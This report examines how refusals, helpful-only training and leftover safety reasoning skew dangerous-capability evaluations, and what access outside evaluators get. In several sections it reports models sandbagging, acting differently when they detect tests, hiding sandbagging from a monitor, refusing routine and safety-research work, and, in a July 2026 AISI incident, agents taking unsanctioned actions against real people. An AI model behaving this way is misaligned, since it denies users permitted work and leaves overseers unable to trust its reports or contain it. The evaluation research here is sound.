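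Refusal also seems less superficial than the argument assumes. Training the Qwen models only in English also made them comply with harmful requests in Chinese, and most existing helpful-only models kept complying even when told to refuse. One of the researchers replied to the reader that compliance could be the superficial habit, because the models professed their old values again when pressed. That is consistent with the regret the models expressed, but not with their failure to refuse when told to.

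A model's comments on an answer are weak evidence of how it will act. *VirtualCrime* (2026) placed models in simulated crimes and questioned them afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both often refused under the stronger form of questioning, although they had differed widely in their tendency to cause excessive harm.

Khursheed and colleagues also looked for signs that their Qwen models were complying despite a strong internal objection. They trained probes to recognise activation patterns associated with different emotions in stories. The probes for guilt and desperation responded more strongly to harmful answers than to harmless ones, but generally still less strongly than the probe for calm. They concluded that the training was probably not hiding strong negative emotions. The probes detect how a model represents emotions, so these results do not establish that it has any.

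The evidence suggests that a model's tendencies to refuse, to condemn an answer afterwards and to behave well elsewhere are partly separate, and that training can change one without changing the others.

### Capability and propensity

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in its behaviour. A model may be able to explain how to build a weapon but tend not to do so. Helpful-only training is meant to change only that tendency, but the results for Claude and Qwen show that other tendencies often change too.

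A helpful-only model can therefore be suitable for measuring the released model's capabilities but not its tendencies. An evaluator who estimated the released Opus 4.5's rate of sandbagging from the helpful-only version would overestimate it. An evaluator who relied on helpful-only Sonnet 4 would conclude that the released model has a preference for fewer restrictions, when the anti-refusal training may have produced that preference.

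Removing refusals can also hide a problem in the original model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four models with their safety training in place would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI laboratory. The tests found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety-related research. These refusals matter to a laboratory that relies on such assistants, and testing a helpful-only version would probably have missed them.

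Constitutional training gives a helpful-only model a more consistent character, but the researchers wrote that character, so the model is no better a substitute for the released one in such tests. A helpful-only model's propensities are most informative about misuse, because someone who steals a model's weights and trains away its refusals may introduce similar faults. Those faults would still depend on the thief's method, since existing helpful-only models differ so much from one another.

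## Whether remaining safety reasoning lowers scores on hazardous tasks

Refusals lower a model's score, as they did for gpt-oss before its retraining. Safety deliberation that remains in the chain of thought could also lower the score of a model that answers every question, and the evaluator could not detect this by counting refusals.

### How a model can lose points

A lower score is easiest to trace to safety behaviour when the model openly refuses. This is harder with a vague or partial answer, such as a safe completion, because the model doesn't always mention that it is withholding something. When SecureBio experts asked two OpenAI models risky biology questions, both gave very generic help. In one case GPT-5.4 explained that it was avoiding an answer that would increase someone's operational capability. The newer GPT-5.5 only suggested other legitimate sources.

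A model can also switch to a safer task and do that one well. Anyone who compares the answer with the request will notice the switch, but an automatic grader with a list of correct answers may just mark the answer wrong.

Reasoning about policy can lower a model's score even if the model then makes a full attempt at the task. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens or steps a model may use, and every passage about the rules uses up some of them. Such a passage may also lead the model to a less direct approach. The final answer shows any resulting error but not the policy reasoning that caused it.

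A model might also sandbag because it considers the task dangerous. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 explained in its chain of thought why it was underperforming, but a model can sandbag without doing so. Ri and colleagues cite several studies in which the chain of thought did not faithfully reflect the computation behind the answer.

| How the model loses points | Visible in the answer | Visible in the chain of thought |
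|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Yes | Usually |
| Vaguer or partial answer | Only if the model mentions it | Sometimes, for example as a list of details to omit |
| Switch to a safer task | Yes, when compared with the request | Sometimes |
| Effort spent on policy | No | Yes |
| Sandbagging | No | Sometimes |

An unannounced partial answer and unspoken sandbagging can therefore be invisible in both places. To an evaluator they look like ignorance.

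METR checked GPT-5 for sandbagging, according to OpenAI's system card. An automatic monitor read 789 runs, including their chains of thought, and found no clear evidence of it. METR's staff also sorted the model's failures by cause and were confident that it failed at least seven tasks because it lacked the ability. But when they read runs themselves, they found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. METR thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to be faking its results, though it accepted that a sufficiently capable model could. METR's tasks measured autonomous software work, which gives a model little reason to hold back for safety, so the result may not apply to hazardous biology.

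### GPT-5.5 with its filters off

SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters in its API, so any refusal came from the model itself. SecureBio also asks developers for versions without safety training, but these checkpoints still had their safety training.

SecureBio gave the later checkpoint four static tests, which consist of questions and answers:

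| Test | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 52.0% | 0% |
| Molecular biology | 56.2% | 0% |
| Human pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

Refusals hardly affected these scores. But the virology test deliberately leaves out overtly hazardous material, so the model had less reason to refuse than if it had been asked to help with a weapon.

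Results differed in the agentic tests, in which the model uses software tools over many steps. One set has three tasks that combine biology with programming. The model refused fully or partly in 23% of runs on one of these, which involves screening DNA orders. Another set has nine tasks that form a protein-design project with possible harmful uses. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times, and the model refused often on most of them. It stated a refusal in every run of the planning task.

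These results cover one checkpoint in one week. An evaluator who had run only the virology and molecular biology tests would have recorded no refusals and might have concluded that the remaining safety training did not matter.

Many of the refusals still contained useful work. After refusing the DNA-screening task, the model typically submitted a partly correct answer. On the protein tasks, it often declined, proposed a less alarming alternative and worked on that, which sometimes produced what the original task required. In one run, it declined to recommend a design tool for the stated purpose but named several suitable ones. In others, it announced a refusal but continued to use its tools and completed some or all of the task.

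SecureBio noticed this partly because the model's raw accuracy on several protein tasks was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which is possible only if some runs with a refusal earned credit. For example, if 14 of 20 runs include a refusal, the other six can contribute at most 30 percentage points to raw accuracy. If raw accuracy is 45%, the runs with a refusal must have contributed at least 15 percentage points.

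A stated refusal therefore doesn't reliably show how much help the model gave. Runs with a refusal are also scored differently in the two sets of tasks. For the DNA-screening task, SecureBio's overall score counts a refusing run as zero, which understates the help a user would have received. For the protein tasks, the raw accuracy includes points earned after a refusal.

Three biologists from SecureBio also spent about 22 hours talking to the two checkpoints. The models usually discussed risky subjects conceptually and withheld practical details, although a harmless-sounding explanation sometimes weakened a refusal. Two of the biologists asked about their own areas of virology but could not tell how much the models knew, because the models refused so often. On other subjects, the later checkpoint consistently gave strong, accurate answers.

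That contrast could mean that safety reasoning made the virology answers worse or that the model knew less virology. SecureBio mentions the models' "blind spots on dual-use topics", which could be either missing or withheld knowledge. OpenAI also notes in its GPT-5.5 system card that the released model differs slightly from the checkpoints SecureBio tested.

### What refusal-corrected scores can and cannot correct

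A refusal-corrected score, which leaves out the questions a model refused, is only an estimate of what the model could score if it answered everything. Suppose a model takes a test of 200 questions, refuses 80 and gets 72 of the other 120 right. Its raw score is 36% (72 out of 200), and its refusal-corrected score is 60% (72 out of 120). Its real score could be anywhere from 36%, if it could have answered none of the refused questions correctly, to 76%, if it could have answered all of them.

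The guess is right only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Let *r* be the share of questions refused, *a* the accuracy on the answered questions and *b* the accuracy the model would have had on the refused ones. Its score on the whole test would then be

(1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

The corrected score is *a*, so it is too high by *r* × (*a* − *b*). In the example, *r* is 0.4 and *a* is 60%. If the model would have got 30% of the refused questions right, its real score is 48% and the corrected score is 12 points too high. At 75%, its real score is 66% and the corrected score is 6 points too low.

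This error is called selection bias, because the model's refusals select which questions count. Its direction is hard to predict. The corrected score is too high if the most alarming questions are also the most specialised, but too low if they concern famous pathogens that many textbooks describe.

The error depends heavily on *r*. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions on rare expert knowledge. Even if its accuracy on the refused questions would have been 50 points lower than on the rest, its corrected score would be off by only about 2.5 points. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens. With the same difference in accuracy, its corrected score would be off by at least 45 points.

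Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few pathogen questions it answered, and also in molecular biology, where it refused more than half of the test. The questions it answered were probably easier, though it may also have known more than GPT-5.5, which was released a year later. SecureBio fades results with many refusals in its charts and adds a warning sign to those with more than 90%. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered, but it would not show how either would have done on the whole test.

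Selection bias can affect a ranking of models even when their refusal rates are moderate. On the test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2%, higher than GPT-5.5's 53.2%, but it refused about 16% of the questions. Its real score could be from 48% to 64%, depending on how many of those it would have answered correctly. The range for GPT-5.5 is roughly 51% to 55%, so either model could have the higher real score.

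Correcting for refusals also does not always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, where the threshold is 80%, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% with refusals and safe completions marked wrong and 83.8% with them marked correct, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. These figures imply that the model withheld a full answer on 18.8% of the questions. Dropping those questions gives a corrected score of almost exactly 80%.

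On agentic tasks, dividing the raw score by the share of runs without a refusal can give a score above 100%, because runs with a refusal may still earn points. In the earlier example of 20 runs, 45% divided by 30% is 150%. SecureBio avoids this by leaving out every run with a refusal statement and any points it earned. On the planning task, that left no runs and therefore no corrected score, even though the model had met many of the criteria.

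METR (2026) had a similar problem with cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, but the margin of error ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. An evaluator who discards refusals can likewise lose the data from the most informative tasks.

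Asking each question several times would narrow the range, because a model can refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports tests in which small reasoning models responded eight times to each harmful request. In many cases where a model had first given an unsafe response, more than half of the eight responses were safe. An evaluator can use the same variation to get answers to questions that a model first refused. If repeated runs produced answers to 50 of the 80 refused questions in the example, 30 would remain unknown, and the range would shrink from 40 points to 15. However, the model might still be cautious in the answers it gives.

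No correction accounts for withheld information that the grader cannot detect. SecureBio counts a partial answer as a refusal only if the model cites a safety concern, so an answer that leaves out a detail without comment counts as an ordinary error. The model in the example got 48 questions wrong. If it had silently withheld the key detail on 12 of them, excluding those 12 as well would raise its corrected score from 60% to 67%.

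### Evidence on models that comply

It is well established that refusals lower scores. In SecureBio's agentic and long-form tests of GPT-5, the ordinary model refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version scored almost full marks on one agentic task and 0.58 out of 1 on a harder version of it. A year later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* showed the same pattern. It covers the version intended for release and a "railfree" version, SecureBio's term for a helpful-only model with its filters off. On a task about screening DNA orders, the version intended for release refused outright, and the railfree version set a record.

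It is only a conjecture that leftover safety deliberation lowers the scores of a model that complies. No published test designed to settle the question has come to light. The closest comparison is in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which gives SecureBio's results for ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 on static tests. Refusals were rare or absent, so they cannot explain much of the difference between versions:

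| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3 | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% |

The helpful-only versions scored lower than the ordinary models in six of the eight comparisons. They should have scored higher if safety deliberation had lowered the ordinary models' scores by much. The largest gaps, on human pathogens, are much too big to be chance variation between runs, since SecureBio ran every test ten times on each model and the results varied by only a few points.

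The helpful-only training may have damaged the models' abilities, which could hide a gain from the loss of safety deliberation. The molecular biology test offers a rough check because it covers ordinary laboratory methods, so general damage should affect scores on it but safety deliberation should matter much less. Human experts found the two tests about equally hard, scoring 32.4% on molecular biology and 30.8% on pathogens, although each expert answered only a selection of questions suited to them. If safety deliberation had been holding the ordinary models back, the helpful-only versions should have lost less ground on pathogens than on molecular biology, but they lost more. Helpful-only GPT-5 lost 10.8 points on pathogens and gained 0.2 on molecular biology, while helpful-only o3 lost 12.3 points on pathogens and 8.1 on molecular biology.

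These figures are evidence against a large effect on questions of this kind, but they do not rule one out on other tasks. The models rarely refused these questions, so they may not have reasoned much about safety either. The effect could be larger on tasks that prompt more safety reasoning, and on tasks the ordinary version refuses, where it gives no answers to compare.

The two versions of GPT-5 also differed in checkpoint and disposition. They date from 13 and 26 July 2025, and checkpoints of one model can differ noticeably. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% for rare expert knowledge in April 2026, but OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 system card lists its score as 59.7%. The difference may reflect a change of checkpoint, settings or both. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that helpful-only GPT-5 took deceptive actions in 28% of runs designed to provoke them, compared with about 4% for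 the ordinary model.

A later pair of results is weak evidence that safety behaviour does lower scores. On a task that involves rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, the release version of GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the tools' performance on average, and the railfree version recovered 85%. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 for approved scientists. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone build a weapon. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of OpenAI's tests of biological risk. On a test of laboratory work, it scored 63.2% compared with GPT-5.5's 55.8% and used fewer tokens. One would expect shorter reasoning and better answers from a model that no longer reasons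 about policy, but OpenAI also gave this model extra training in the life sciences, and a model that knows more biology may need less reasoning to reach an answer.

Other researchers have measured how safety training affects ordinary problem-solving. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method that cut a small Qwen model's rate of harmful responses on one benchmark from 38.2% to 9.6%. The model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. On a distilled version of R1, a rival method called STAR-1 made the model safer than ThinkSafe did but left it about three points less accurate. The effect of safety training on ability therefore varies. However, the reasoning tests were harmless and unlikely to prompt reasoning about safety, so they could not detect a loss of ability that occurs only on hazardous tasks.

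### A test with matched questions

A direct test would use pairs of questions, one hazardous and one benign, that are equally difficult and need the same skills. For example, one might be about why a procedure failed with a dangerous organism, and the other about why a similar procedure failed with a harmless one. Evaluators would give all the questions to both the safety-trained model and a variant with its refusals removed.

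Each variant's score on the benign questions minus its score on the hazardous ones is its hazard gap. If safety behaviour lowers scores on hazardous tasks, the gap should be wider in the safety-trained model. With invented numbers:

| Variant | Benign questions | Hazardous questions | Hazard gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Unrestricted | 67% | 64% | 3 points |

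The difference between the gaps, 9 points, estimates how much the safety behaviour lowers scores on hazardous questions. The unrestricted variant scores 3 points lower on the benign questions, presumably because removing the safety behaviour did some damage. That damage doesn't distort the estimate as long as it affects both kinds of question equally. Comparing only the hazardous scores, 58% and 64%, would have given an estimate of 6 points.

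Evaluators need to handle open refusals separately, because the conjecture is about models that comply. If either variant refuses a question, the evaluators can drop that question and the one paired with it from both variants' scores. The remaining questions are still matched, but the result applies only to those about hazards mild enough for the safety-trained model to answer.

The unrestricted variant's own 3-point gap could mean that the hazardous questions are slightly harder, or that this variant also has some safety deliberation left. Evaluators could tell these apart by testing a comparable model that never had safety training. If it shows the same gap, the two sets of questions are probably not well matched in difficulty.

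Evaluators could also check the chains of thought by running each question several times and comparing the runs that contain safety deliberation with those that do not. Lower scores in the runs with deliberation would support the conjecture but not prove it, because something else about those runs might have caused both the deliberation and the errors. Regenerating the chain from just before a safety passage, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did to find out when models decide to refuse, would provide stronger evidence. If continuations that return to the problem score higher than those that discuss the rules, the discussion is probably lowering scores.

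Matching the questions would be difficult. Human experts would have to rate or answer both questions in each pair, because the tested model's scores cannot also be used to measure how hard the questions are. The benign question must also not trigger safety reasoning, and many ordinary biology questions do. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a blog post by the biology software company LatchBio, reports that GPT-5.5's API refused 40% of routine research tasks and that the model itself refused another 4% after working on them. Nearly every system LatchBio tested refused routine tasks more often than tasks written to imitate a threat. If the benign questions also trigger safety reasoning, both scores fall, and the gap between them understates how much that reasoning lowers the hazardous score.

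SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* offers a partial template for such a test. BioTIER combines prompts that a model should refuse with 144 harmless ones, some of which come close to risky subjects. It measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right, so it would need answer keys and prompts matched for difficulty.

The test would also have to be large. If models get about 60% of the questions right and answer each one once, roughly 1,500 pairs are needed for a 5-point drop in score to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the estimate). Repeated runs would reduce that number, as would accounting for both variants answering the same questions. By comparison, SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, and its test of rare expert knowledge has 96.

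## What outside evaluators are given

A test with matched questions needs a version of the model that does not refuse. If the model's weights are unpublished, only the developer can supply that version. The developer also decides how long an outside evaluator may use it and whether the evaluator can read the chain of thought. These terms determine which safety behaviours can still distort the results.

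*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classifies access by how much of a model evaluators can see and change. With "black-box" access, they can only send prompts and read the output. "Grey-box" access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data or see some of its internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token. With "white-box" access, they can inspect and change everything inside the model. These labels do not indicate how much safety behaviour remains. Evaluators who can only send prompts have black-box access whether they are testing a helpful-only model with its filters off or a fully safeguarded model before release.

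### From the public model to the right to fine-tune

At minimum, an evaluator gets the public model, with every filter on and its safety training intact. Tests of this version may greatly understate what the model can do. OpenAI reports that under standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of a software flaw. In Daybreak Blue, a configuration for vetted security professionals, it completed 92%. Even in Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in another test of advanced cyber work.

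Testing through a public account can also change the test conditions, because OpenAI may ban an account that looks risky or make its models refuse more of that account's requests. An evaluator who asks hundreds of questions about dangerous pathogens could easily look risky.

The evaluator could try to jailbreak the public model instead, but this is becoming harder. On a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts designed to jailbreak earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld unsafe help 5.8% of the time, while Astra did so 97.3% of the time. Better protection against misuse therefore makes tests run without special access less informative.

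If the developer switches off the system-level filters, the model still has its safety training. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in this form, and it refused almost nothing on some tests and much of the work on others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also has developers' filters switched off for its cyber tests, according to its *Incident Report*. Switching off the filters may be enough when a model rarely refuses the tasks, as with gpt-oss and o3 in cybersecurity. On other tasks, a reasoning model may still refuse, switch to something safer or leave out important detail. It may also weigh its rules in a chain of thought that the evaluator never sees.

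A helpful-only checkpoint should end most refusals. Some may remain, as they did in helpful-only Sonnet 4.5, and the training used to remove refusals may have reduced the model's ability or changed its other behaviour. Even when evaluators have a helpful-only checkpoint, some published scores may come from a different one. SecureBio had both a safety-trained and a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra, but OpenAI's reported scores for SecureBio's knowledge tests come from the safety-trained one, corrected for refusals.

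Evaluators who are allowed to fine-tune a model can remove its safety behaviour themselves. Charnock and colleagues argue that this gives a more reliable upper bound on capability. They specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning, which matters because a service that screens out harmful training examples would also block anti-refusal training.

Fine-tuning can still leave some safety behaviour in place. If the examples of compliance are vague, the model may stop refusing but continue to leave out details. A score may also stay low because the evaluator trained the model badly. If the score rises, some of the increase may come from new skill the model gained during fine-tuning, which is why Wallace and colleagues reported the effect of anti-refusal training separately.

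Fine-tuning may also restore knowledge that the developer tried to keep out of the model. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the pretraining data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. A fine-tuned model's score can therefore show what a determined user could train the model to do, which may be more than the released model could do if it stopped refusing.

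### Access to the chain of thought

An evaluator may get a helpful-only model but see only its answers, or get a safety-trained model and see all its reasoning. The safety-trained model will probably score lower on hazardous tasks, but its chain of thought may show why. Charnock and colleagues note that access to the chain of thought can help evaluators tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on ability.

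Some evaluators see only a summary of the model's reasoning. When AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks, according to OpenAI. Even a complete set of summaries could omit a short remark by the model about withholding a detail.

Apollo Research's test of Astra for deception and sabotage shows what evaluators can learn from the full chain of thought. Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 50.6% at the "max" setting. It rarely misbehaved, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence about its alignment, because of these remarks and the short testing period. An evaluator who saw only Astra's actions might have found the low rates of misbehaviour reassuring. Apollo had to use GPT-5.5 as the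 comparison for how often Astra mentioned being evaluated, because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

OpenAI's own practice supports the evaluators' case. Its internal testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguard policies while they searched for jailbreaks. OpenAI says this made weaknesses easier to find than seeing only the model's responses. Four private companies that also looked for jailbreaks received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which is more than an ordinary user gets.

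However, the chain of thought is becoming less informative. Astra's chains are shorter than its predecessor's and more often empty or nearly empty. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra has a time horizon of about 31 minutes on competition mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

OpenAI also instructed both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The models were following instructions, so the result does not show that Astra hides sandbagging without being told to.

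### Documented arrangements

The table lists what developers gave outside evaluators in 2025 and 2026. "Not stated" means the source in the last column does not give this information, so the evaluator may or may not have had that access.

| Developer and model | Evaluator | Safeguards off | Chain of thought shown | Length of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio (capability tests) | Classifiers off for two checkpoints, one of them helpful-only | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
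| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Not stated | Yes | "Limited", no figure | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Not stated | Yes, for two days | Three days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Irregular (cyber tests) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Four private companies (jailbreak tests) | None, since the safeguards were under test | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
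| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Cyber classifiers | Not stated | Not stated | AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Biological filters | Not stated | 2 to 9 April 2026 | SecureBio |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Cyber classifiers | Not stated | Not stated | AISI |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Not stated | Not stated | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |

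None of these sources describes an evaluator who had access to both a helpful-only model and its chain of thought, which would show most directly whether a model still reasons about safety after it stops refusing. None describes an outside evaluator fine-tuning a model either.

Evaluators probably had more access than some of the blanks suggest. AISI's account of Mythos 5 mentions a step that an agent considered, which suggests that AISI's staff could read at least some of the reasoning. METR read GPT-5's chains of thought in 2025 when it checked the model for sandbagging.

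AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in 2026. AISI expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025. AISI calls that agreement a research memorandum, which by itself does not establish which versions of Google's models AISI can test, or for how long.

### Legal and voluntary commitments

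The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Code is less specific about access, which may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes.

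Charnock and colleagues argue that this does not tell a company what to provide, and propose matching the three phrases to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Their proposal would make the Code easier to apply, but the labels alone would not specify whether an evaluator gets a version that refuses. A company could describe its access as black-box whether or not it supplied a helpful-only model or the chain of thought.

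Under AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". For a test of dangerous capabilities, this arguably means access to a model that does not refuse. But the standard does not specify when a particular form of access is necessary, so a developer could read it more narrowly.

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a period that included six weekdays, and Apollo had access to Astra for three days, both far short of 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues estimate that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually have no time to design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. A short period also makes deeper access less useful, because an evaluator with three days could hardly collect examples, retrain a model, check that the retraining had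 worked and then run the capability tests.

But a longer evaluation period may delay a release, and the developer must assign staff to support the evaluators. The model may also change so much during that time that the tested version no longer represents the released one. A developer could reduce this problem by giving evaluators an early checkpoint for preparation and a late one for the final measurements.

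Much of this access is voluntary. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often arrange external assessments that no law requires, and AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". A developer can therefore offer an evaluator narrower terms for its next model.

### Theft, misuse and accidents

Evaluators want wider access mainly to avoid missing a dangerous capability. Outside testing also provides a check on the developer, which has an interest in a favourable result. But evaluators who can use only a model that refuses cannot check the developer's claims about what the model can do when it does not refuse.

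Developers risk losing valuable secrets. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from its next-token probabilities, and white-box access might allow someone to reconstruct some of the weights. Evaluators who work with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Leaked fine-tuning examples or a leaked list of a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers.

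Misuse is a more direct danger with a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. The potential harm grows with the model's ability. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them even within the company, and it paused internal work that did not meet its new controls. If an outside evaluator had weaker security, an attacker might find it easier to target the evaluator than OpenAI.

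Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can issue accounts that expire, limit each person to the information they need, record what they do and require nondisclosure agreements. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work on the developer's premises. Other industries already use such measures, but that does not show how well the measures would protect a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Some of the technical tools, such as secure enclaves (protected computing environments), are not yet efficient enough for reliable large-scale use.

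The risk also depends on the kind of access the evaluator needs. Measuring the capabilities that a model's refusals hide usually requires a helpful-only version with its filters off, which evaluators can use without seeing its weights or activations. Supplying this version adds to the risk of misuse but exposes little of the developer's design, while fine-tuning and white-box access expose more. A company worried mainly about theft could therefore still supply a helpful-only model, but one worried mainly about misuse would have more reason to withhold it.

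Keeping the weights on the developer's servers does little to prevent accidents, because an AI agent acts through whatever tools and network connections the evaluator provides. In describing its safeguards for Astra, OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate risk from malicious use, present both during development and after release.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well a model can carry out an attack. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. It also gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools.

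On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI later found that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

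Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers AISI's disclosure and one from a second testing organisation. It reports that the models sometimes compromised outside systems.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These figures are poor estimates of how often each model would act this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online, and later agents found and used them.

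The incident supports developers' concern about accidents. It is not evidence about helpful-only models, because AISI describes switching off the cyber classifiers and does not mention removing any safety training. AISI had not told the agents to avoid such actions, partly because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, but the training evidently did not prevent the actions.

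The agents misused internet access that AISI had given them, but did not break out of their test environment. AISI identifies several other causes, including the difficulty of the task and the lack of real-time monitoring. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. But some agents went beyond those limits even when they had everything they needed.

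To address these causes, AISI is introducing finer control over internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved within its limits. None of the announced changes involves turning the classifiers back on. In October, AISI published an update on its new security measures and the remaining work.

Removing internet access would be simpler. Irregular, a security company, reported that it tested Astra without a connection to the public internet. But a human attacker would have a connection, so a test without one may understate what the model could help an attacker do.

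Clearer instructions also seem to help. AISI later put Astra in simulated cyber tests where an internet connection appeared to be available. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour in a real one could differ. A helpful-only model might be less likely to follow such limits, since Khursheed and colleagues found that most existing helpful-only models complied with harmful requests even when instructed to refuse.

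### The reported exclusion of AISI from testing Mythos 5.1

Anthropic responded to the incident by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening containment and monitoring, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), an article on the technology news site eWeek. The article also cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

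That report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Cabinet Office, a British government department, told the newspaper that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its partners, including Anthropic. This neither confirms nor denies the claim. Without a direct statement from Anthropic or AISI, both the exclusion and the reason for it remain unconfirmed.

If the report is correct, the decision marks a change. In September 2025, Anthropic described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but it restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let AISI test it, so the restriction alone does not explain the decision. The July incident might explain it, but that is speculation.

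Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated tests, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. It cautions that these rates do not predict real-world behaviour. Testing by AISI before release could have provided an independent check on the improvement while Anthropic could still change the safeguards.

AISI can presumably still test Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available configuration of the same model. But for cybersecurity and biology, such a test would measure the model with its additional safeguards on, so it could miss capabilities that Mythos users already have.

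## How to check that a supplied variant is unrestricted

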